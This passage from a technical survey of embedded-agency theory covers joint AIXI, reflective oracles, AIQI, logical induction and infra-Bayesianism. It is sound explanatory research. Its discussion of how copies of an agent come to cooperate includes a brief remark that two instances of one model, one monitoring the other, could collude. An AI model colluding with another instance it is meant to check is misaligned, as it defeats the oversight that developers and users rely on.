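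The mixture's error must come from the probability it assigns to the sequence stopping, because if one rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, they converge to the right percept on the same sequence. With rescaling, the joint mixture learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether it also learns random environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They also describe a variant that lets hypotheses predict actions but gives them no extra weight for doing so. Up to a constant, its total surprisal on the percepts is no higher than that of AIXI's mixture or the joint one.

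None of this proves that joint AIXI would behave badly. In the theorem, an adversary chooses the troublesome actions, and joint AIXI might never take them when choosing for itself. Nobody knows whether it learns to act well in ordinary environments.

This work bears on two of the four problems of embedded agency: embedded world models and, because it treats actions as evidence, decision theory. It only partly solves the anvil problem. A joint hypothesis can predict that a blow to the agent will make its later actions worse, but joint AIXI ignores this prediction when it plans because it assumes it will pick the best action at every later step.

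### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Joint AIXI still lies outside its own set of hypotheses, and adding the missing agent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two players model each other, and player 1's best policy is missing from player 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes player 2's predictions and may change player 2's best policy, which may now be missing from player 1's hypotheses. Adding that policy can change player 1's best policy again, and so on. Solving this "grain-of-truth problem" requires a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who use that set. Such a set is useful because, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993, Bayesian players with a grain of truth in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

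The known solution uses reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program, an input and a number $p$, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$ and no if the probability is lower. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

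The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer either way would be false. If the oracle flips a fair coin instead, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

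Reflective AIXI weighs all the environments that programs with such an oracle can describe. It is a program of this kind, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it and its rivals. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. A program can therefore keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers until each guess settles, though it can't determine when that has happened. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, which goes further than any other variant here towards solving the problem of embedded world models for an agent with unlimited computing power. But because its computing power is unlimited, it's unclear what it would do with a chance to improve itself.

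### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with a grain of truth. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions and percepts together, and the agent updates its beliefs on both. Its mixture $\rho$ provides a self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$, which forecasts its next action, and an environment model $\rho(e\mid h,a)$, which forecasts the percept that would follow an action. If the true universe, including the agent, is among the hypotheses, both forecasts converge to the truth.

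One version of the agent also plans with its self-model. It looks a single step ahead and scores each action by

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\rho(\cdot\mid h,a)}\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V_\rho(h\,a\,e)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the next reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V_\rho$ is the discounted reward it expects if it goes on to act as the self-model forecasts. This agent could take the anvil into account, because a universe in which the blow ruins its later choices has a low $V_\rho$. It would first need some evidence for such universes, perhaps from watching similar machines break.

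To secure the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that another kind of oracle exists, which answers questions about the mixture $\rho$ itself. A reflective oracle assigns an arbitrary output to any program that would run for ever without producing one, which distorts the universal prior. The new oracle avoids this distortion, but all agents that use it must share the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

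### Cooperation between similar agents

These joint beliefs can change the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator receives 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the other player cooperates. A player who treats $q$ as fixed expects $2q$ from cooperating and $3q+(1-q)=1+2q$ from defecting, so defecting is always better by 1.

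An exact copy, however, would make the same choice as the player, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the other player is a copy with probability $s$ and an unrelated stranger otherwise, cooperating yields 1 more than defecting with probability $s$ and 1 less with probability $1-s$. An embedded agent therefore cooperates when $s$ exceeds 1/2.

Meulemans and colleagues show how two copies that don't know they are copies could reach this point. The copies play repeatedly but consider only the current round, so the prospect of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. Copies always choose the same action, while strangers do so only by chance, so each round of mutual defection raises $s$. In the table below, $s$ starts at 0.2, and the second column gives the share of the prior held by policies that would have defected in every round so far.

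| Rounds of mutual defection | Share of policies still possible | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if policies that always defect make up a quarter or more of the prior, $s$ never passes 1/2 and the agents defect forever.

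This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason evidentially because they update their beliefs about the universe on their own actions. An agent that treats its actions only as causes can also cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. It then cooperates because of a false belief that its choice affects the other player's.

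The outcome depends on the prior probability that the other agent is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that the universal prior always links an agent's policy to its environment. A copy is far more likely than any particular different agent, but there are so many possible different agents that together they may be more likely than the copy. Which is more likely depends on the choice of universal computer, which critics of AIXI already object to as arbitrary.

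The cooperation also rests on a belief that the agents never test. Each thinks that if it defected, the other would too, but once both have settled on cooperating, neither defects. In the limit, the self-model gives defection a probability of 0, so the forecast of what would follow it becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by taking the limit of models that give defection a small chance, but different models can give different answers. The program that had to choose between $5 and $10 also had no sound way to work out what would follow from the action it didn't take.

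In general environments, this freedom means that equilibrium rules out almost nothing. Any deterministic policies are optimal under some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent might believe that any change of habit would bring disaster. So these results bear on decision theory as well as embedded world models, but they do not settle what an agent should believe about the actions it rejects.

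Instances of the same AI model are real examples of similar agents, and developers and users do not always want them to cooperate. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another does not want the two to collude, just as the police in the prisoner's dilemma want the prisoners to betray each other.

### A universal agent without a world model

AIXI and the variants above all predict percepts. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that predicts only the return from each available action, meaning its own discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability it acts at random. It learns to predict returns by Bayesian updating on a record of its history that includes the returns it received. Because it only knows a return $H$ steps later, it enters returns in the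 record at intervals of at least $H$ steps.

AIQI also needs a grain of truth. Its returns depend on its later actions, which depend on its forecasts, so its hypotheses must include the correct forecast for an agent that uses those same hypotheses. Reflective oracles make this possible. Kim and Lee prove that, given a grain of truth, AIQI can be set up for any $\varepsilon>0$ so that, with probability 1, its expected return eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. AIQI's random actions let it test options it wrongly rates as bad, which AIXI never does in the betting example. The same method repairs an earlier optimality proof for Self-AIXI, an agent with separate models of itself and its environment, provided that agent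 also occasionally acts at random.

But "from its current position" is a weak standard. If a random action drops the anvil, no policy could earn any reward afterwards, so AIQI still counts as optimal. An agent that explores at random forever will eventually try any fatal action that remains available.

Random exploration also undermines cooperation between copies. If two copies explore independently, one will sometimes defect while the other cooperates, and the defecting copy will learn that defection earns more reward. Kim and Lee prove that groups of AIQI agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the agents care little about later rounds, this means mutual defection apart from the occasional random move.

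AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. Given a history produced by another policy, it learns that policy's returns and may never find a better policy. AIQI has no explicit world model in which it could appear, so it is relevant to the problem of embedded world models only because it has to predict itself.

### Agents smaller than their world

The agents described so far all have unlimited computing power, but a real embedded agent is smaller than its world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from this limit in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, using Conway's Game of Life as an example of a world. The game is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program. An agent is a finite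 patch of the grid, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. If the world can affect the internal state only through the input cells, the patch behaves exactly like a policy in the standard model, and the rest of the grid behaves like its environment.

In this world, the anvil is an input that leaves the internal cells in a state from which they no longer compute anything useful. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed something similar in 2012, an agent that is only a collection of bits in the world's memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

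Lewandowski and colleagues add an objective. They prove that the size of an agent's internal state limits its capacity, so that some patterns of behaviour are beyond it. They then define the agent's *interactivity* as

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past}),$$

where "future" and "past" are strings of the agent's inputs and outputs, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores about 0, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores about 0, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but that the past makes predictable, and the agent's capacity limits how high the score can go.

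No program can compute this interactivity score, so the team approximates it by the difference in prediction error between a frozen predictor and one that keeps learning. The agent tries to make this difference as large as possible. They prove that such an agent does worse if it stops learning, though this is nearly true by definition, since the two predictors are then the same. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. A deep linear network sustained its score, and adding layers raised it considerably, but a nonlinear network's score collapsed.

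This work addresses how an agent should use limited capacity, a part of the world-modelling problem that reflective oracles leave out. It has less to offer on goals. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest interactivity as an extra reward to encourage exploration, but designers would still have to specify what they want the agent to do. Robust delegation comes up only in Meulemans and colleagues' one-step planner, which forecasts how its own policy will improve as it learns. None of these models addresses subsystem alignment, because each treats the agent as a single unit with no parts that could pursue their own goals.

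## Logical induction: learning the results of computations not yet run

An agent can be unsure what a computer will output for two reasons. It may not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss it didn't see. Or it may know both the input and the program, but not have had time to work out the result. In the first case, the agent can look at the coin, and Bayes's rule describes how its beliefs should change. The second kind of uncertainty is called *logical uncertainty*, and the agent can reduce it by thinking for longer, without observing anything. Every embedded agent has logical uncertainty because it is smaller than the world it reasons about. Some of this uncertainty is about the agent itself, since its next decision is the output of a computation it hasn't finished.

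Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the result of a computation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic anything implies a true mathematical statement, so "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that otherwise a bookmaker can offer you a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows the digit can offer such bets to anyone who doesn't know it.

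*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the requirement so that the reasoner only has to withstand bookmakers whose strategies a reasonably fast program can compute. Levine suggests that such a reasoner could be useful to an agent that meets an unfamiliar program, because the agent may need a probability of cooperation long before it can prove whether the program will cooperate.

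### Prices, proofs and traders

A logical inductor gives every sentence $\phi$ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ on each day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues treat this probability as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow *deductive process* outputs a growing list $D_n$ of the theorems proved by day $n$. For example, $D_n$ might contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

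A trader is a program that determines each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. It must compute its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, so it can run for longer each day. Its order sizes must also vary continuously with the prices.

Traders often hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. To value these, consider every *plausible world*, meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, the trader *exploits* the market when the set of values

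$$\Bigl\{\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr) : n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day } n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader risks a finite amount for unlimited possible gains. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, spending five dollars in all. Once the deductive process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world, even if no proof ever settles $\phi$ or $\psi$ separately.

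### A mispriced pattern

A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. For each input, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it requires running the program, which takes longer for each successive input.

Suppose only two traders bet on these sentences. A sceptic with 9 dollars values each sentence at 50 cents, and a pattern trader with 1 dollar values each at a dollar. To decide how many shares to buy, each trader subtracts the price from its valuation, in dollars, and multiplies the difference by four times its wealth. If the answer is negative, it sells that many shares instead. The market sets the price at which purchases equal sales. The first price is 55 cents, and the pattern trader buys 1.8 shares from the sceptic for 99 cents. When the program finishes, those shares pay 1.80 dollars. The traders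 then bet on a later sentence that nobody has yet checked, and so on.

| Bets settled | Pattern trader's wealth (dollars) | Price of the next unchecked sentence (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 55 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 59 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 72 |
| 5 | 6.86 | 84 |
| 10 | 8.73 | 94 |

The trader uses its profits to buy more, which pushes up the price until little profit remains. By then the market assigns probabilities close to 1 to results that the deductive process may not reach for years.

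### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does this for all polynomial-time traders at once. It first needs a way to find prices at which a given trader cannot profit. If $T(V)[\phi]$ is the number of shares of $\phi$ the trader would buy at prices $V$, define

$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\phi)=\max\bigl(0,\min(1,\,V(\phi)+T(V)[\phi])\bigr).$$

This map raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the map leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what costs a dollar and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so its total gain by any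 day is less than one dollar.

Next, the algorithm merges all the traders into one. It lists every polynomial-time trader and makes a copy of each for every whole-number budget $b$, scaling down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars in a plausible world. The merged trader places the orders

$$F_n=\sum_{k\le n}\sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\,B^{b,k}_n,$$

where $B^{b,k}_n$ is the order of trader $k$ with budget $b$. The copies can lose at most $\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\,b=2$ dollars between them. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would therefore bring the merged trader unlimited gains too. But the algorithm sets its prices against the merged trader, which never gains as much as a dollar, so no trader exploits the market.

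Continuity also prevents paradoxes. If traders could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. But a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a sequence of such sentences (one for each day), the price converges to 50 cents and gets so close that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random.

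### What a logical inductor learns

Many other properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs work by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. The limits form a consistent probability distribution that assigns 1 to theorems, 0 to sentences that can be refuted, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. In the limit, a logical inductor also gives any string of observations at least a constant fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's universal prior gives it.

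One theorem covers patterns like the one in the example. If a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Where no trader can find a pattern, the inductor bases its probabilities on frequencies. A trader has time to compute the $n$th digit of π by day $n$, but the Ackermann function grows so fast that no trader could compute the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ in time. If there is no shortcut for predicting these digits, the inductor's probability that the digit is a 7 approaches 10%, and stays near there until the inductor can determine the digit. The inductor also learns how sentences are related. In the program example,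 its probabilities for the outputs 0, 1 and 2 eventually sum to about 1, even when it can't determine which output is correct.

Logical inductors are well calibrated in the sense that about 80% of the sentences they assign a probability of about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this proportion settles down in the long run. The proportion may never settle down. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A probability of 50% is then right for each sentence considered alone, but after a block of a billion true sentences it will look far too low.

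An inductor also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and to trust its later ones. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\bigl[\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\bigr]\gtrsim p,$$

so if it supposes that it will one day be more than 95% sure of something, it is already at least about 95% sure of it on that supposition. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "greater than $p$" with a gradual one, because the inductor should not always defer to its later self. For example, suppose a sentence states that its own price next week will be below 50 cents. If the price next week will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, whatever the later self believes.

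This partly solves the problem of robust delegation, where Löb's theorem prevents an agent from fully trusting its own proofs. Although a logical inductor for arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, it learns to expect no proof of a contradiction within $f(n)$ symbols, for any computable function $f$. But the self-trust theorem covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, and an agent that builds a successor also needs to know whether the successor will share its goals.

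### Guarantees without deadlines

All these results describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, or on each of the first billion days. We also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a computable function gave, for every provable sentence and every margin $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. We could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a day on which the price breaks this guarantee. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1. But no program can decide provability in general, so no such function exists.

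The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, because it simulates an ever-growing list of traders and finds its prices by brute-force search. An agent with an urgent decision cannot direct it to the relevant sentences either. Garrabrant and colleagues offer logical induction as an ideal that might inspire practical methods, like Solomonoff's theory, though unlike Solomonoff's predictor it is computable.

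A finite version of the trading test is already practical. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) treats a language model's probability of answering "yes" to a question as a price $q(\phi)$, and measures the largest profit that a trader could guarantee itself:

$$\mathrm{Inc}(q)=\max_{\lVert x\rVert_1\le1}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_\phi x_\phi\bigl(w(\phi)-q(\phi)\bigr).$$

Here $x_\phi$ is the number of shares of $\phi$ bought (negative if sold), the trader can hold at most one share in total, and $w$ ranges over the consistent truth assignments to a finite set of sentences. If a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the trader can sell half a share of each for 60 cents and will owe exactly 50, so the model's score is at least 0.1. The trader can also profit if the model gives different answers to the same question in two languages. This yields a number for a real system today, which the logical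 induction criterion cannot do. But a model could get a perfect score of zero with consistent but false beliefs, whereas a logical inductor has to learn from what the deductive process proves.

### Actions the agent never takes

A logical inductor has beliefs about its own computations, so an agent can use it to estimate the expected utility of each action, given that the agent takes it, and then pick the best. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how such an agent can fail to choose $10 over $5, a problem that also defeats the proof-searching program in *Embedded Agency*. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so the market cancels it, and the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day.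 The criterion doesn't penalise this trader because it penalises only traders that lose money.

A reply to the post points out that an inductor which always gives probability 1 to what it has already proved would choose correctly here. This doesn't help much when the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to, which is when it most needs logical induction. Another reply suggests funding traders to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. But the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, so keeping the market's probability of that action above a minimum isn't enough.

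The agent could instead act at random on a small fraction of days, as AIQI does. It then learns to take the $10, but like AIQI it risks trying a fatal action. It can also learn the wrong lesson from random trials, because an action taken at random is less predictable than one the agent chooses. Suppose the agent receives the banknote it takes plus $1,000 multiplied by the inductor's probability that it will take the $5. If it nearly always takes the $5, it gets about $1,005 a day, but about $1,010 on the rare days when it takes the $10 at random, since the inductor can't foresee those days. It concludes that the $10 is better, switches, and ends up with little more than $10 a day. For the same reason it learns, like AIQI, to defect against a similar agent.

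Researchers have tried to define better beliefs about actions the agent does not take. Benson-Tilsen modified the algorithm to keep separate prices for each possible action, but it records past prices only for the actions the agent took. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* proposed using the inductor's beliefs from an earlier day, when it knew less about what it would do, but its author later added that it has major flaws. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers giving up the attempt, on the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

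*Two Major Obstacles* describes a further problem, which would remain even if the agent knew the consequences of each action. The agent sees a secret bit, which is 0 or 1, and then takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also wins a large prize if a powerful predictor, who can't see the bit, expects that it would have taken the $5 on seeing a 0. An agent that sees a 0 has nothing to gain from taking the $5, so it takes the $10. The predictor foresees this, so the agent never wins the prize. Poker players face the same problem, since a player who always folds weak hands reveals a strong hand by staying in. A Bayesian agent can solve it by going back to the prior it had before it saw the bit and choosing the best policy for both cases. Nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, whose earlier beliefs are the product of less thinking rather than a prior of this sort. Before it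 learns the bit, such an agent would want to commit to taking the $5 on a 0, so it has a reason to replace its own decision procedure.

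## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when the true environment is not among the hypotheses

While a logical inductor deals with computations that an agent has not had time to finish, infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose complete descriptions of the world are all wrong because the world is too complex for it to describe. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing the theory in 2020 as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims to prove how an AI will behave over time in an environment nobody knows in advance. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described embedded agency and self-improvement as sources of the same difficulty, since an agent that reasons about itself cannot have a perfect model of itself. The theory's hypotheses describe part of the world and make no predictions, even probabilistic ones, about the rest.

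### How low regret can hide a fault

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a simple example of Bayesian learning going wrong. A learner assumes that every flip of a coin has the same unknown chance of heads. In fact, the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side it has just been seeing, but the coin then lands on the other side for the entire next run, which is twice as long.

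Actions can go wrong too, even when a policy has low regret under every hypothesis. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers an agent whose hypotheses are all "bandits", environments in which the chance of each observation depends only on the latest action. Suppose one action incurs a loss of 1 and the other incurs none. A policy might take the worse action while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then switch permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, this policy wastes two moves on average, which is negligible over a long life. But if the observations always alternate, the environment is not a bandit, and the policy takes the worse action for ever.

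Adding hypotheses that predict alternation removes this fault but not others like it. The policy could instead misbehave as long as 1s appear at exactly the square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1). No environment with finitely many states reliably produces this pattern, but it is simple, and a richer world might well produce it.

### Credal sets and the max-min rule

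A credal set $\kappa$ is a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The agent considers all of them possible and has no view about which is likelier. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The agent picks the action with the best worst case:

$$a^*\in\arg\max_a\ \min_{\nu\in\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}[r(a,b)],$$

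where $r(a,b)$ is the reward for action $a$ if the world is in state $b$. As Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out, including the mixtures and the boundary makes no difference to the choice, because they never change the worst case.

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet pays 1 if the ball drawn has a colour you named.

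| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

The rule prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people make the same choices, but no single distribution is consistent with both, since the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. The rule also violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. Betting on black and betting on yellow are each worth 0, but tossing a fair coin to decide between them guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning.

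This caution helps when someone else chooses the bets. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism*, a skilled predictor, Omega, asks one of two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks the choice of question is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents. But the Bayesian is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that the Bayesian will get wrong, for an average loss of 47.5 cents. An agent whose credal set covers every way Omega might choose declines to bet. A Bayesian could decline too, but would need a model of how Omega chooses.

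Updating a credal set on new facts can make your choices inconsistent over time. Suppose you hold the bet on "black or yellow", learn that the ball is not yellow, and may now switch from black to red. If you apply Bayes's rule to every distribution in the set, the worst-case probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so you switch. But this plan amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which you would have rejected before the draw.

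Infradistributions, the theory's more general objects, prevent this reversal. They contain pairs $(\lambda\mu,b)$, in which $\lambda$ is a weight on the distribution $\mu$ and $b$ is a constant. The value of a bet $f$ is

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)}\bigl(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\bigr).$$

The constant $b$ records what the agent would have won if events had gone differently. If yellow had probability $y$, then once yellow is ruled out, the remaining colours have total weight $1-y$, and $b=y$ because yellow would have won. Black is now worth $(2/3-y)+y=2/3$ whatever $y$ is. Red is worth $1/3+y$, which is $1/3$ at worst, so the agent keeps to its plan.

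### Partial hypotheses and their regret bounds

An infra-Bayesian learner's hypotheses are *laws*, which limit what can happen without fixing its probabilities. For example, the law "every odd-numbered bit is 1, and the rest may be anything" allows every distribution over sequences with 1s in the odd places, so it can be true even if no program could generate the other bits. Suppose an agent can either pass or bet on each bit, gaining one point if right and losing one if wrong. Under this law, it can guarantee one point per pair of bits by betting that the first is 1 and passing on the second.

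Regret now measures the shortfall from this guaranteed amount. Let a law $M$ assign a credal set $M(a)$ to each action, and let $f^M(a)$ be the worst expected reward of action $a$ under it. Over $T$ rounds, the regret of policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Bigl(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\theta\models M$ means that environment $\theta$ obeys the law. The environment can pick a different member of the credal set each round, in response to everything the agent has done. Researchers call the imaginary adversary who makes these picks Murphy. If each pair of bits is a round, a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds means that the agent expects to earn at least 9,900 points. If the even bits happen to be all 0, it could have earned 20,000, but this guarantee doesn't promise any of the extra points unless the agent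 also has a law that predicts those bits.

A law can also specify that the odd bits are usually 1. Solomonoff's rescaled predictor learns bits that are always 1, but nobody knows whether it would learn bits that are only usually 1. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a general way to build laws for a world too large to model, by merging many detailed states into one coarse state and letting the credal set cover every way the details might behave.

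Kosoy proved that, for a broad class of laws, an algorithm can keep its regret over $N$ rounds growing only about as fast as $\sqrt N$, as in ordinary bandit problems. For example, suppose the algorithm sets the traffic lights in a city whose residents drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total of trips is steady, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A law can specify the expected total and leave the split open. The algorithm then learns to set the lights almost as well as if it had known the expected total from the start and prepared for the worst split.

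Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, generalise this with a decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up in order to learn. In one version,

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma=\min_p\max_M\Bigl(\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[f^{\bar M}(a)\bigr]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\bar M$ is the agent's current estimate of the environment, $p$ gives the probabilities of its actions, and $D$ measures how far $\bar M$ lies outside the law's credal set. A good $p$ ensures that, for every law $M$, the agent either expects nearly the reward that $M$ guarantees or takes actions that would test $M$ against $\bar M$. $\gamma$ sets how much lost reward a given amount of information offsets.

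The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea taken partly from logical induction. Each law has a bettor that profits if the law is true and the estimate violates it. A pessimistic bettor profits when the estimated reward is higher than the actual reward. The market needs this bettor because an estimate can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. For example, if the law is that an action yields a reward of at least 0.7, and the action always yields 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is too high but consistent with the law.

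Appel and Kosoy show that the coefficient largely determines which sets of laws an agent can learn, given good enough estimates. They also improve the regret bound for tasks made up of repeated episodes with a limited number of states, where Murphy influences each move between states. Their bound grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, while the best earlier one grew as $T^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, that is 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring other factors. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

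Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies prediction without action. Physics limits where a car can be in a second's time, but the driver decides where it goes within those limits, so someone learning the physics should predict a set of positions. If the true law allows the set $h^*(x)$ in situation $x$, and $y$ is what happens, a predicted set $\alpha$ is correct when

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

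In set-valued prediction, the learner predicts a set of outcomes, which must include what happens and nothing that the law governing the environment forbids. In ordinary online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to $N$. Kosoy proves that set-valued prediction adds exactly one more possibility, growth at about $\sqrt N$.

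This third rate arises because the learner never finds out directly that a prediction was too broad. For example, suppose there are infinitely many switches, and each can show 0 or 1 when pressed, except for one unknown switch that can show only 1. The learner can predict "either" for a switch until it has shown $\sqrt N$ 1s and no 0, and then predict "only 1" unless a 0 appears. Over $N$ rounds, it makes at most $\sqrt N$ mistakes by being too cautious about the special switch. It also makes at most $\sqrt N$ by being too confident about other switches, because a switch must show 1 in $\sqrt N$ rounds before the learner can make such a mistake about it.

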